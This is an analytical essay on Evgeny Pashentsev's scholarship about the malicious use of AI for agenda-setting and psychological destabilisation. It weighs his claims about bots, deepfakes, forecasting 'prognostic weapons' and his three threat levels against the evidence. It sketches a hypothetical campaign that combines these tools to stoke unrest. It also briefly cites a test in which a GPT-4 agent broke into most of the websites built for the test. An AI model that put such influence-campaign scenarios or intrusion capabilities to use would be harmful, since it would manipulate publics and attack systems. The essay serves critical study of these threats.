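# Evgeny Pashentsev on AI, agenda-setting and political stability

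## Who Pashentsev is, what he has written and the terms he uses

Evgeny Pashentsev is a Russian historian and scholar of strategic communication, the study of how states and organisations plan their communication to reach political goals. Since 2018 he has written about the malicious use of artificial intelligence (MUAI), which is the deliberate use of AI to do harm, and particularly about harm done to a society by psychological means. He often writes about agenda-setting, or influence over which issues people think important. Pashentsev argues that hostile states, terrorist groups and self-interested elites could use AI to gain that influence and so destabilise a country or the relations between countries. He wrote many of these texts with co-authors, most often the political scientist Darya Bazarkina.

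### Posts, funding and research group

For most of this period Pashentsev has worked at the Diplomatic Academy of the Russian Ministry of Foreign Affairs. He was a leading researcher there in 2018, according to the biographical note to his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Issues of National and International Psychological Security*. In June 2023 the academy's *Under the editorship of the Chief Researcher* (2023) listed him as Chief Researcher of its Institute of International Relations. He gave the 2018 talk at the Foreign Ministry, during a round table on freedom of expression online that the ministry's press department organised with the state media group Rossiya Segodnya and two other bodies.

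Pashentsev is also affiliated with St. Petersburg State University, where he was a senior researcher in the School of International Relations in 2019. His byline on *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*, a Russian International Affairs Council article about his 2024 report, lists him as a professor and chief researcher at the university. By 2018 he was also director of the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting, the Moscow body that publishes his reports.

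Russian public money has supported much of the work. In the 2018 talk, Pashentsev described a long-term information security project backed by St. Petersburg University and hoped that grants in this area would total about 60 million rubles by 2021. The projects were to focus especially on psychological operations against Russia that used AI, and to build tools to counter them. One planned tool was the fuzzy cognitive map, a diagram of causes and effects with an estimated strength for each link, which lets an analyst change one factor and trace the effects on the others. A later grant from the Russian Foundation for Basic Research and the Vietnam Academy of Social Sciences funded expert surveys.

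Pashentsev also coordinates Research MUAI, an international group of scholars that dates from 2019. Its members had published more than 40 journal articles by late 2021, as Pashentsev (2021) wrote in *Experts on the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Members from Russia, Romania and France took part in a panel at St. Petersburg State University in November 2020, according to *Challenges for international psychological security with use of artificial intelligence*, an account on the site of the Latin American news agency ALAI. Bazarkina spoke about *Kybernetiq*, a terrorist magazine that uses technical subjects to attract recruits. Pashentsev spoke about artificial general intelligence, AI that would match people at all kinds of tasks. He thinks it can unsettle a society before anyone has built it, because people already fear for their work and their purpose in life.

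### The texts in order

- November 2018: the talk at the Foreign Ministry. Pashentsev later described it as the first systematic treatment of the link between MUAI and international psychological security.
- February 2019: a talk at Rossiya Segodnya, *Artificial Intelligence and challenges to international psychological security in Internet*. Its subjects include bots, forecasting programs and deepfakes (AI-made video, images or audio that show a real person saying or doing what they did not).
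- Early 2019: Bazarkina and Pashentsev (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security*, set out the main definitions, a catalogue of threats and some scenarios of terrorist attack.
- October 2020: Pashentsev (2020), in *Malicious use of deepfakes and political stability*, argued that cheap and improving deepfakes are a growing threat to democracy. He opposed a complete ban, since deepfakes also have socially useful applications.
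- November 2021: "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence through Agenda Setting: Challenges to Political Stability", a seven-page paper in the proceedings of the *3rd European Conference on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* (2021). Pashentsev is its only author.
- December 2021 and December 2022: two reports on surveys of experts. Nineteen people from ten countries answered the questions for the 2021 report, and twenty-five from twelve countries those for the 2022 report, according to his column for the Russian International Affairs Council.
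- 2023: *The Palgrave Handbook of Malicious Use of AI and Psychological Security*, which Pashentsev edited, with 23 contributors from 11 countries. He wrote seven of its 25 chapters alone, including one on agenda-setting, and four more with colleagues.
- April 2024: Pashentsev (2024), in *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, coordinated studies of ten members of BRICS, the group of states that Brazil, Russia, India and China founded. The report sorts threats into three levels, according to the part AI plays in the psychological harm.
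- 2024: Pashentsev, Blekanov and colleagues (2024), in *Malicious use of artificial intelligence and challenges to psychological security in China*, took up one of those countries at greater length.

### Agenda-setting

The 2021 paper draws on agenda-setting theory, which Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw named in 1972 in *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*. According to Mercadal (2021), they found that the mass media have an important effect on which issues voters consider most important. McCombs and Shaw had asked voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues of the 1968 presidential campaign, and had compared the answers with the weight the news media gave each issue. The two rankings matched closely, but the match alone cannot show whether the news led the voters or followed them, and later researchers have put much effort into that question. Researchers have also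 applied the theory well beyond American elections. Kazun (2017), in *Agenda-Setting in Russian Media*, set out to test it on the Russian press.

Agenda-setting concerns salience, meaning how prominent an issue is in people's minds, which is easy to confuse with persuasion. Suppose a local newspaper puts bicycle theft on its front page every day for a month. By the end, more readers name theft as the town's biggest problem, ahead of the leaking school roof that worried them before. They may still disagree about whether the answer is more police, better locks or longer sentences. The paper has moved theft up the agenda without changing anyone's opinion of what to do about it. A column that turned supporters of more police into supporters of better locks would have been persuasion. Changing the agenda may be enough for someone who wants to destabilize a town, because residents who spend the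 month arguing about theft neglect the roof.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev use a simpler version of the theory, taken from a 2018 report by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. It holds that the more often people see certain content, the more important they think it is. This suits an argument about bots because it depends only on frequency, and repeating content is what bots do most easily. McCombs and Shaw studied a slightly different situation, in which editors at newspapers and broadcasters chose what to put first and audiences knew whose choice it was.

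At the 2020 panel, Konstantin Golubev, a historian at St. Petersburg State University, disputed whether the older theory still holds online. He argued that the idea of a few professionals setting the news agenda had lost its relevance. What people see now depends on algorithms, other users' likes and views, and their own habits, and influencers reinterpret professional news after it appears. ALAI gives the title of Golubev's paper as "Oppositional News Channels on Youtube: Threat to Information Security". If Golubev is right, a hostile actor would have to work on many small agendas at once instead of capturing a single one, and automation might help a good deal with that.

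Pashentsev condensed the conclusion of the agenda-setting paper in the introduction to the December 2021 expert report, which he signed ten days after the conference. He listed eight advantages that AI can give psychological operations, in attack or defence. He judged that two already existed, namely the volume of information an operator can generate and the speed of generating and spreading it. He considered the other six still in development: the believability of the information, the strength of its intellectual and emotional effect, data analysis, prediction, methods of persuasion and the use of AI in decision-making. He called the assessment "qualitative and rather approximate" and the conclusion preliminary.

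In Pashentsev's later article for the Russian International Affairs Council, the list has nine entries, and he counts six as achieved. Some of the apparent advance comes from changes to the list, which drops methods of persuasion and adds new ways to educate people with intelligent systems. He still counts credibility and emotional force as unachieved. Yet the same article describes CounterCloud, a disinformation experiment whose creator used widely available AI tools, at a cost of less than $400 a month, and reported that the system wrote convincing content 90 percent of the time. This evidence suggests that Pashentsev was, if anything, too cautious about how believable machine-made text had become.

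### Psychological security and malicious use

Agenda-setting matters to Pashentsev because he treats the public mind as something a state can fail to protect. His underlying term for this protection is psychological security. Bazarkina and Pashentsev begin with the American psychologist Abraham Maslow, who held that once people have met their basic physical needs, they next need safety, including stability and confidence about the future. They then turn to Russian writers who apply the idea to whole societies. They adopt a definition of national psychological security as the protection of citizens, social groups and the population as a whole from negative psychological influences. A second definition, which they take from the scholar G. V. Grachev, is narrower because it covers only the influence of information that causes "dysfunctional social processes".

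They wrote their own definition of international psychological security (IPS). Studies of psychology in international security existed, but, they report, "we have not found studies that would define IPS". They define it as the "protection of international relations from negative information and psychological influences". Those influences include deliberate efforts by states, non-state groups and supranational bodies to destabilize the international situation for competitive advantage, whether brief or long, local or global, open or hidden. Pashentsev repeated the definition almost unchanged in 2024. In the February 2019 talk, he explained that he thinks the subject is urgent because governments that have lost their psychological balance could stumble rather easily into a world war.

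The definitions depend heavily on the word "negative". A forged video of a president declaring war is a clear case of negative influence. But a true report of corruption can also frighten citizens, set off protests and bring down a cabinet, and the ministers who lose their posts will consider that process dysfunctional. The definitions contain no test of truth and do not specify who decides which influences are harmful, so anyone who applies them has to supply that judgement.

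Bazarkina and Pashentsev also distinguish psychological warfare from the wider pressure that states put on one another. They give the example of economic sanctions, which mainly weaken an opponent's finances and, as a further effect, wear down its will to resist. Psychological warfare directly targets the opponent's public consciousness, though often covertly, and its ideal result is total victory without bloodshed.

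Pashentsev connects AI to all this through the term MUAI. The 2019 article classifies MUAI without giving a formal definition. Its main scale starts with practices already in use, followed by existing capabilities that nobody has yet used for harm, capabilities that current research may produce, and risks that nobody has identified. Other scales cover territory, speed, openness and damage. The damage scale runs from "insignificant" to "catastrophic", with no thresholds between grades. Pashentsev defined MUAI in the 2021 expert report as "an intentional antisocial action, whether in explicit or implicit form". The requirement of intention excludes accidents and, for now, an AI that acts on its own account. In the February 2019 talk, Pashentsev stressed that the threats he was listing came from the selfish interests of "asocial reactionary groups" and had nothing to do with any bad intentions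 in the software.

### The debt to the 2018 report on malicious use

The phrase "malicious use" had become prominent a few months before Pashentsev's first talk. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin, Clark and colleagues, 2018), a report by twenty-six authors, surveyed how criminals, terrorists and states might misuse the technology. It defined malicious use loosely, as all practices "intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups, or a society", and divided the threats into digital, physical and political security. Pashentsev's definition keeps the intention but replaces the harm to security with the word "antisocial". It therefore depends more on what kind of actor commits an act than on what the act does. This leaves more room for disagreement, since rival governments seldom agree on which of them is serving society.

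Bazarkina and Pashentsev cite the report for two threats. One is the conversion of commercial systems into weapons, such as drones that deliver explosives or autonomous vehicles that someone makes crash. The other is that AI lets attackers act from much further away, in space and in time. They add a psychological consequence to each. A series of crashes, especially with celebrities among the victims, could set off an international media storm, and the surprise of a remote attack could destabilize relations between states. The original report treats the explosion as the harm to prevent, while Bazarkina and Pashentsev are at least as interested in the panic afterwards and in who might exploit it.

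Brundage and colleagues had already covered targeted propaganda and manipulated video under political security. Pashentsev claims to add an account of how such tools work together. In 2024 he acknowledged the growing literature on malicious use of AI but found little that dealt systematically with psychological security. He argued that studies of deepfakes, bots or predictive analytics one at a time miss how these tools strengthen one another when a single campaign combines them. This causal claim can be tested. If it is right, a campaign that uses several of the tools together should move public attention more than the same tools do separately.

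## How AI could be used to set a hostile agenda, in his account

Pashentsev claims that these tools strengthen one another. An attacker might use them in sequence against a government that is about to raise the price of fuel. Automated accounts would post about the increase so often that people began to see it as the country's most important problem. Software that detects emotion in public posts would show which groups were angriest, and a forecasting program would indicate the weeks when protest was most likely. In one of those weeks, invented people with realistic faces would share a forged video of a minister mocking the poor. Protests would spread, neighbouring governments would take sides, and the country's leaders would have to respond before anyone had established that the video was false.

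In their 2019 article, Bazarkina and Pashentsev describe every tool in this story as a separate threat, but they do not present the whole sequence. They explicitly state three of the links: repetition makes content seem more important, deepfakes can provoke financial panic or even war, and AI can speed up a crisis until governments have no time for an informed decision. They also combine tools in two scenarios about terrorists. One pairs chatbots with sentiment analysis, software that reads texts for emotion, and the other pairs forecasting with influence on the agenda. The remaining links are inferences from what they wrote, especially the idea that bots would use emotional data to choose which issue to repeat.

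### How strong each link is

The step from repetition to importance is the closest to agenda-setting in the ordinary sense. By 2024 Pashentsev had added personal targeting to it. In his article for the Russian International Affairs Council, he described VotivateAI, a maker of campaign tools close to the US Democratic Party. Its software could call thousands of voters nonstop and produce personalized videos to motivate them to act. He finds it easy to imagine malicious actors using such videos in a crisis. But personalized messages can make an issue prominent only if they share a subject, so personal targeting may be more useful for persuasion than for setting an agenda.

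The account is weaker on sentiment analysis. Bazarkina and Pashentsev define it as a way to find emotionally loaded words that reveal an author's opinion of a topic, in sources such as blogs, forums and polls. They say it could be very effective in psychological warfare but don't explain how it would work on a whole public. In their scenario, terrorists use it to single out individual people, not issues. Emotional words also may not lead to political action, as when thousands of people insult a football referee online. Pashentsev's agenda-setting paper appears in the proceedings of the *3rd European Conference on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, which also contain a separate paper on sentiment analysis by Yury Kolotaev, a doctoral student in his research project. So Pashentsev's own circle has to some extent studied the tools one at a time, which he criticizes others for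 doing.

Bazarkina and Pashentsev's examples of a triggering event involve forged video and invented people. They mention a possible fake video in which Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announces a plan to take over the Temple Mount and the Al-Aqsa mosque in Jerusalem. They also describe face-generating software from the chip company NVIDIA, which produced blurry portraits in 2017 and sharp ones in 2018, and suggest that someone could use it to invent a celebrity's illegitimate child with a perfect family resemblance. They see a further danger in people no longer trusting any recording. That distrust would partly weaken the chain, because the public would doubt the forged video too, but it would also doubt a leader's on-camera denial.

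Finally, Bazarkina and Pashentsev think AI makes a crisis unfold faster and over a wider area, though it does not change how people experience one. Subordinates still lose confidence in their leaders, and leaders still have to make important decisions under stress. In the 2024 article, Pashentsev illustrates this with an exercise in New York that rehearsed that year's US election. Former officials and technology executives faced fake telephone calls telling elderly voters in Arizona that polling places had closed, and fake videos of poll workers in Miami dumping ballots. The falsehoods spread across the country before the authorities had worked out what they were. That outcome was part of the scenario, so the exercise does not show how likely it is.

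### What AI adds to psychological operations

In the 2021 agenda-setting paper, Pashentsev mainly explained why AI makes an attack more dangerous than older propaganda. In his view, the eight advantages create new threats to agenda-setting and political stability. Some let propagandists do more of what they have always done, while others, he argues, change the nature of the work by opening new ways to affect people psychologically. The table compares his 2021 judgements with those in the longer 2024 list.

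| Advantage of AI in psychological warfare | His judgement in 2021 | His judgement in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amount of information an operator can generate | Achieved | Achieved |
| 2. Speed of generating and spreading it | Achieved | Achieved |
| 3. New ways to obtain and process data | In development | Achieved |
| 4. Forecasting with AI | In development | Achieved |
| 5. Decision-making that draws on AI analysis of big data | In development | Achieved |
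| 6. New ways to educate people with intelligent systems | Not listed | Achieved |
| 7. Credibility of the generated information | In development | Not yet achieved |
| 8. Strength of its intellectual and emotional effect | In development | Not yet achieved |
| 9. A higher level of thinking, through general AI and a closer union of people and machines | Not listed | May need scientific breakthroughs |

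Bots depend on the first two advantages, while sentiment analysis and forecasting depend on the third and fourth. The triggering event depends on the seventh and eighth, which he still considered missing in 2024. So by his account, an attacker that year could flood the public with material and predict when people would be restless, but could not yet rely on a forgery to convince or move them. He cites his own 2022 work for this judgement, which may explain why it appears in the same article as newer evidence of convincing machine-made text.

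The list covers only what an operator can do. An operator with all nine advantages could still fail to change what people think important. *Personal Data Protection in Russia and the Risks of Malicious Use*, by Pashentsev, Blekanov and Chernobrivchenko (2023), also leaves out the public's response when it accuses the United States of "high-tech agenda setting" that depends on AI and openly serves military and political interests. As evidence, it quotes a Microsoft executive on the technology sector's help in moving Ukraine's government data to data centres across Europe, and General Paul Nakasone, then director of the US National Security Agency, who confirmed offensive, defensive and information operations in support of Ukraine. Nakasone's admission about information operations is relevant, but the paper does not identify any audience whose priorities changed.

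### The societies he considers vulnerable

In the 2021 report, Pashentsev argues that malicious use of AI is far more dangerous for a "sick social organism" than for a healthy one. The symptoms he lists include economic crisis, extreme inequality, failing democratic institutions and conflict between states. He points out that the fortunes of the world's billionaires grew from 8 to 13 trillion dollars in 2020, while the number of hungry people rose from 690 million in 2019 to 811 million. Bazarkina and Pashentsev add a loss of confidence in political parties and state institutions to these symptoms. Rivalry between states matters to them because a third party, such as a terrorist group, could inflame it.

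In his column on the 2022 expert survey for the Russian International Affairs Council, Pashentsev cites the war in Ukraine as a sign that conditions are getting worse. He blames the war on NATO's eastward expansion and does not mention Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022.

The general argument is plausible, since a rumour about a bank does more harm when other banks are already failing. But existing crises also make the effect of AI harder to isolate. A country with high unemployment and a hated government may see unrest without any bots, so unrest there is weak evidence that bots caused it.

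Pashentsev's main historical example, Hitler's rise to power, has the same difficulty. He writes in the 2021 report that corporate-funded manipulation of public consciousness ensured Hitler's victory in the 1933 Reichstag elections. Later in the report, he attributes fascism to a combination of skilful propaganda, a ban on alternative channels of information and open violence. The second explanation, in which propaganda was only part of the cause, is more convincing.

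### Prognostic weapons and EMBERS

The most distinctive tool in the 2019 list is the "prognostic weapon". Bazarkina and Pashentsev use the term for forecasting methods, built on big data and AI, that let someone "correct the future from the present in one's own interests" and against the objective interests of the target. The owner uses the forecast to change an event rather than just prepare for it, for example by turning a protest that would have faded into a lasting conflict.

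Bazarkina and Pashentsev give the example of EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates), a programme launched in 2012 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. The "surrogates" are indirect signs of a future event, such as changes in Twitter posts or economic indicators. They report that EMBERS processed about five million messages a day and delivered more than 50 forecasts of civil unrest for the next 30 days. Each forecast gave the date, the place, the type of event and the part of the population that would protest, along with any uncertainties. The programme also covered disease outbreaks and elections. In the February 2019 talk on ALAI's site, Pashentsev connected it with South America in particular, and mentioned the street clashes in Venezuela in February 2014 and the unrest in Brazil before President Dilma Rousseff lost office.

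Neither the article nor the talk gives an accuracy rate, and without one the figures are little help in judging how valuable EMBERS would be to an attacker. The five million messages a day and the 50 forecasts measure only how much the system takes in and puts out. A useful forecast has to pick out the unusual day. If a capital city has a protest on 25 days out of every 30, a program that predicted one every day would be right five times out of six, but its owner would learn almost nothing.

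In Bazarkina and Pashentsev's second scenario, terrorists in a country with religious tensions use a program that predicts unrest and time an attack to coincide with it. Bots then spread messages blaming the government, a religious organisation or a foreign state. Bazarkina and Pashentsev argue that an attack does more political damage when people are already in the streets and already suspect whoever is blamed. They think such messages could win over a large part of the population to the terrorists' side if the elite and much of the population belong to different denominations. They also want governments to use forecasting to prevent unrest.

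Although they describe this scenario as combining forecasting with "levers of influence on the agenda", the bots in it do little agenda-setting. A massacre during a protest would lead the news without them. The bots influence whom people blame, which is persuasion. The scenario may still be a realistic danger, but it gives little support to the claim that AI can destabilize a country by changing which issues people care about.

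In the February 2019 talk, Pashentsev goes further than in the article. He imagines a program that predicts a demonstration of about 10,000 people with several victims, after which the government survives. Terrorists try to make the outcome worse, then consult the program again and adjust their plans. This would require much more than EMBERS offered, since the outputs he and Bazarkina list for it do not include the number of victims or whether a government survives. Repeated correction also requires a program that can predict the effects of a new action. A program that has learned which signs usually come before a protest may not be able to predict what happens when somebody interferes. Pashentsev does not discuss this difference, although the idea of a prognostic weapon depends on it.

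### Three levels of threat

To put these tools in order, Pashentsev divides threats to psychological security into three levels. They differ in how directly AI acts on people's minds:

- At the first level, someone spreads a false image of AI itself, either too frightening or too hopeful.
- At the second, someone uses AI to do harm whose main aim is not psychological, such as a cyberattack on a power station. Fear is a by-product.
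- At the third, someone uses AI mainly to damage or control the way people think, as in a campaign of deepfakes against a political opponent.

He calls the third level the highest because an actor with reliable psychological control over an enemy would need the other two only as support. The levels are not ranked by damage, and in the 2024 article he accepts that the first two could be catastrophic, for example if they led to a third world war.

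He uses a drone attack to show how a threat can move between levels. Terrorists who use drones against civilians create a second-level threat, whose "communication effect" is panic and shock. If they accompany the attack with a broad information campaign, perhaps also using AI, the threat reaches the third level. In the 2021 report he used the term "combined attack" for a similar case, in which the perpetrators first inflate expectations of AI and set off a speculative boom on the stock market, then add physical attacks and a psychological campaign.

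The drone example does not fit the scheme neatly. Pashentsev separates the second level from the third by the main aim of the attack, but terrorists usually attack civilians to frighten a much larger number of people. By that test, many drone attacks would belong to the third level from the start. In his example, the attackers add a campaign to the drone, which changes their means rather than their aim. The second level works better for crimes that the perpetrators would prefer to keep quiet, such as data theft. It also covers AI that finds weaknesses in websites. In 2024 Pashentsev cited a University of Illinois experiment in which an agent running on GPT-4 broke into 73.3 percent of the websites that the researchers had built for the test.

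Another problem is that the first level may not involve any use of AI. Pashentsev himself says that AI plays no direct part in the harm at this level. A columnist could spread a false image of robots without using AI. Pashentsev defines malicious use of AI as deliberate antisocial action, so he can still count the columnist as antisocial, but it is a stretch to say that the columnist has used AI maliciously.

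The first level includes hype as well as fear, and Pashentsev gave hype more space in the 2021 report. He noted that the combined market value of Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft had risen from 4.9 trillion dollars at the end of 2019 to about 10 trillion in November 2021, and asked whether a bubble was forming. He then described a worldwide "game based on inflated expectations", played on audiences that a crisis had made easier to manipulate. However, high share prices alone do not show that anyone intended to deceive investors, since honest enthusiasm can also produce a bubble.

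In 2023, Pashentsev and his co-authors applied the first level to a case from Moscow. The city's metro lets passengers pay by face recognition, but fewer than 2 percent of Muscovites had signed up after a year and a half. They say that opponents of technological progress and human rights activists deliberately encourage the negative attitude by arguing that such systems exist to control citizens. Pashentsev and his co-authors call this a vivid example of a first-level threat. Yet they also list the theft of biometric data, and its use for blackmail, among the technology's risks. A privacy objection to face recognition is not a false image of AI just because it slows the system's adoption.

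### Fear of losing work

The line is hard to draw even with goodwill, as unemployment shows. In 2024 Pashentsev gave the "horror stories" that robots and AI will soon force everyone out of work as an example of a first-level threat. In the 2021 report he called the major public concerns about AI "completely unfounded" and connected them with a possible movement of new Luddites. But in 2019 he and Bazarkina had counted fear over lost jobs among the conditions that make a terrorist attack harder to contain. They cited forecasts that 30 percent or more of jobs, including well-paid ones, would disappear within two to three decades, and a World Bank report that technology would threaten more than 65 percent of jobs in developing countries.

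These positions are partly compatible, because the horror stories are about all jobs in the near future and the forecasts are about some jobs over decades. In the 2024 article, Pashentsev considers it very unlikely that AI will threaten most people with unemployment in the short term, but thinks it could destabilize politics in the medium term. He is particularly worried about decisions to replace workers on a large scale without retraining them or creating other jobs. He also cites a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, whose combined forecast gave a 10 percent chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116.

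The phrase "completely unfounded" is still unjustified. The 2021 report itself contains a greater fear than those he dismisses. It warns that AI could contribute to "techno-fascism" and the "almost conflict-free liquidation of the population" as automation proceeds in the interests of a narrow oligarchic elite. An anonymous account that posted this prediction every hour would look very much like a first-level threat. Pashentsev distinguishes a warning from an attack by whether the speaker deliberately distorts the facts, but he offers no method for determining this.

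### Synthetic information products

The most extreme item in the 2019 list is a future "synthetic information product", an idea Bazarkina and Pashentsev take from a 2018 book on AI and crime by Elena Larina and Vladimir Ovchinskiy. It would resemble malicious software made of separate modules, but would act on people instead of computers. Some modules would drive large numbers of people into depression. Hidden "suggestive programs" would then appeal to their habits, stereotypes and even psychophysiology to get them to perform strictly defined actions.

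Bazarkina and Pashentsev introduce this idea with "It can be imagined" and cite no experiment to support it. The comparison with software is doubtful, because a program runs in much the same way on identical machines, while the same message affects people very differently. Depression is also an odd first step towards mass action, because depressed people commonly lose energy and interest and so might be harder to mobilise.

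Pashentsev came closer to describing a mechanism in the 2022 column. Researchers had reversed the goal of an AI system that designed medicines, so that it looked for the most toxic substances, and it listed 40,000 in under six hours. He suspects that an AI system reversed in the same way could find the best ways to harm the public mind. But the chemists' system could rank molecules because it could estimate how toxic each one was. To rank messages, an attacker would need an equally reliable estimate of how each one affects millions of people, and Pashentsev does not suggest where it would come from.

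In a 2024 article, he uses a similar phrase, "synthetic AI products", for the more modest idea of products that combine several technologies. He warns that this combination could make hacking or misusing them more damaging. This idea does not require anyone to program a depressed population, and existing systems can be tested for it.

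## How far the evidence supports him

Pashentsev supports his account with bot statistics, deepfake incidents, country studies and expert surveys. Most of this evidence shows that someone could mount an attack or has tried to, and very little of it measures changes in what the public thinks is important.

### The bot figure

In 2019 Bazarkina and Pashentsev began their entry on agenda-setting by stating that "bots made up over 50 percent of all online traffic in 2016". They took the sentence almost unchanged from the Center for a New American Security's *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2018), whose online edition names no study. The year and the number match Imperva's *Bot Traffic Report 2016*, so the figure very probably comes from there. Imperva, which sells protection against bots, examined 16.7 billion visits to 100,000 randomly chosen websites on its network and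 attributed 51.8 percent of the visits to bots.

A visit here means that a program requested a web page. Almost a quarter of the traffic came from "good" bots, such as those that index pages for search engines, according to Axios' *Most Internet traffic comes from bots, not people*. The most active bot, with 4.4 percent of the traffic, was also in this group. It belonged to Facebook's mobile app, which fetches pages so that people can read them without leaving the app. Harmful bots made up about 30 percent, and most of those posed as human visitors in order to attack a site, often by flooding it with requests. Bots can do all of this without posting anything. Their share of visits was highest, at 93.3 percent, on sites with ten or fewer human visitors a day, where there are very few people to influence.

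The same think-tank report gives a more relevant figure, estimating that bots made up 9 to 15 percent of Twitter accounts. But agenda-setting depends on what people see, and even this figure only counts accounts. An account with no followers may post all day without anyone reading it.

In the 2021 report, Pashentsev cites a better measure of how often people attempt manipulation. Researchers found organized manipulation campaigns on social media in 70 countries in 2019, up from 48 in 2018 and 28 in 2017. Some of the increase may come from researchers looking harder, and the count includes campaigns that didn't use AI. It also doesn't fit well with an account focused on foreign attackers, because in each of those countries at least one political party or government agency had tried to shape attitudes at home.

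Pashentsev's column on the 2022 survey misreports another technical claim. He writes that Gato, a system from the AI company DeepMind, could outperform human experts in 450 tasks. DeepMind claimed only that Gato reached at least half of the expert score on about 450 of 604 tasks. Neither error refutes his argument, but both make the technology look closer to mass influence than the original sources do.

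### Deepfakes, real and imagined

Pashentsev and Bazarkina mix things that have happened with things that might. The table separates them.

| Case | Did it happen? | What it shows about the public agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Pornographic deepfakes of actresses and singers | Yes | Serious harm to individuals, but no national effect |
| Hobbyists' altered videos of Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin, Barack Obama and Hillary Clinton | Yes | That people could imitate leaders |
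| Deepfakes that tricked companies into sending money | Yes | That a forgery can convince a particular victim |
| A fake announcement by Benjamin Netanyahu about Jerusalem's holy sites | No, hypothetical | Nothing yet |
| A celebrity's invented illegitimate child | No, hypothetical | Nothing yet |
| An AI avatar of a South Korean presidential candidate | Yes | That an avatar can attract attention, with no measure of its effect on votes |

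The examples that would destabilize a country are hypothetical. The forged Netanyahu video, for instance, can't serve as evidence that such a video would work. It is still reasonable to prepare for one, since a government that waits for the first case may have very little time to respond.

Figures in the 2024 BRICS report suggest that people who make deepfakes have mostly been after money. Pashentsev cites Sumsub, a company that checks people's identities for businesses, which found 88 percent of the deepfake cases it detected in 2023 in the cryptocurrency sector and another 8 percent in financial technology. A company doing this work would seldom come across a political deepfake, so the figures show that deepfake fraud is an established crime but not how common political deepfakes are.

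Pashentsev's most interesting real case is AI Yoon, a digital double that Yoon Suk-yeol's team made for South Korea's 2022 presidential campaign. It looked nearly identical to the candidate but used saltier language and made jokes suited to memes. Seven million people visited a website to ask it questions, and its remarks made headlines. Pashentsev writes that the avatar "helped him win the election". He worries that an avatar could make voters overestimate a politician's qualities, and that a real person will find it harder and harder to compete with a double that never needs rest.

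The visits and headlines are decent evidence of salience, at least for the candidate himself, but weak evidence of any effect on votes. Yoon won by less than one percentage point, so almost anything in the campaign could have been decisive, including the avatar. Nobody can tell whether the avatar was decisive without knowing how the same voters would have behaved without it. The campaign also presented AI Yoon openly as an avatar, and a party advertising its own candidate by new means is quite different from a hostile actor destabilizing a state.

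### Cases from the BRICS countries

His group's work on the BRICS countries includes a similar case from India. Before the Delhi assembly election of February 2020, the Bharatiya Janata Party recorded its local leader, Manoj Tiwari, speaking in Hindi, and used AI to make versions in which he appeared to speak English and Haryanvi. The party sent them to about 5,800 WhatsApp groups. A party official later complained that somebody else had altered a video of Tiwari without permission, which shows how quickly a campaign can lose control of the technique. The number of groups measures how widely the videos were sent, not how many people watched them or whether they changed their minds.

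The Chinese cases raise a different problem because they do not clearly show an intent to cause political harm. In 2017 Tencent withdrew two chatbots after one of them, answering a user who praised the Communist Party, called the regime corrupt and incompetent. The researchers do not accuse the developers of trying to discredit China. Without a culprit who intended harm, the episode falls outside Pashentsev's own definition of malicious use, although it does show that a chatbot can spread a political message its owner did not want. In 2019 investigators found a fake login page for the Chinese Foreign Ministry's email. Its makers apparently wanted passwords, though they could later have leaked what they stole to embarrass Beijing.

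A Russian case comes closest to agenda-setting. In 2017 Google said it would lower the ranking of articles from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in its search results. Pashentsev and Bazarkina treat this "deranking" as the opposite of using bots to promote a subject, and as a possible malicious use of AI that a company carried out openly. They are right that a search engine can affect salience far more directly than a bot can, because it determines what appears first. Whether Google's decision was malicious is a political judgement. Like the other cases, this one does not show an effect, because it includes no comparison of what Google's users thought important before and after the change.

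### The expert surveys

For the first survey, Pashentsev invited 58 specialists from fourteen countries. He looked mainly for researchers in politics, international security and law who had already shown an interest in AI's role in society. Between June and October 2021, 19 experts returned 18 usable questionnaires: seven from Russia, three from Vietnam, and one each from Belarus, Belgium, Cuba, France, Poland, Romania, the United Kingdom and the United States. Two researchers completed the British questionnaire together, and Pashentsev counts them separately in the results. He discarded two questionnaires from unknown senders.

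Pashentsev reports that he already knew 21 of the 58 people he invited and seven of the 19 who replied. About a third of his acquaintances and a third of the strangers therefore replied, so personal loyalty does not seem to have decided who did. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because people who study a threat for a living are more likely than others to think it serious. At least two of the respondents, Sergey Sebekin and Vitali Romanovski, later wrote chapters for his BRICS report.

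The experts were asked thirteen questions. Nine were open, with a combined limit of 700 to 800 words for the answers, and covered topics such as the most relevant threats in the world and in the expert's own country. The other four were multiple choice, with four options, and asked how much malicious use of AI raises the threat to international psychological security, now and by 2030, in the world and in Northeast Asia.

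| Answer | World, 2021 | World, by 2030 | Northeast Asia, 2021 | Northeast Asia, by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly | 5 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Noticeably | 10 | 9 | 12 | 9 |
| Only slightly | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional or no answer | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The shift towards "strongly" is clear, and no one in a group drawn from ten countries expected the problem to shrink to a slight one. But Pashentsev also gives the results as percentages, which suggests more precision than 19 people can provide, since each person accounts for more than five percentage points. The experts also had no agreed meaning for "noticeably", so one might have used it for a few ugly election campaigns and another for a real danger of war. And they estimated how much a threat had grown, not how much damage anyone had done. Pashentsev thinks the disagreement about the present may come partly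 from the "limited statistical base", and he calls for research that combines expert surveys with other methods.

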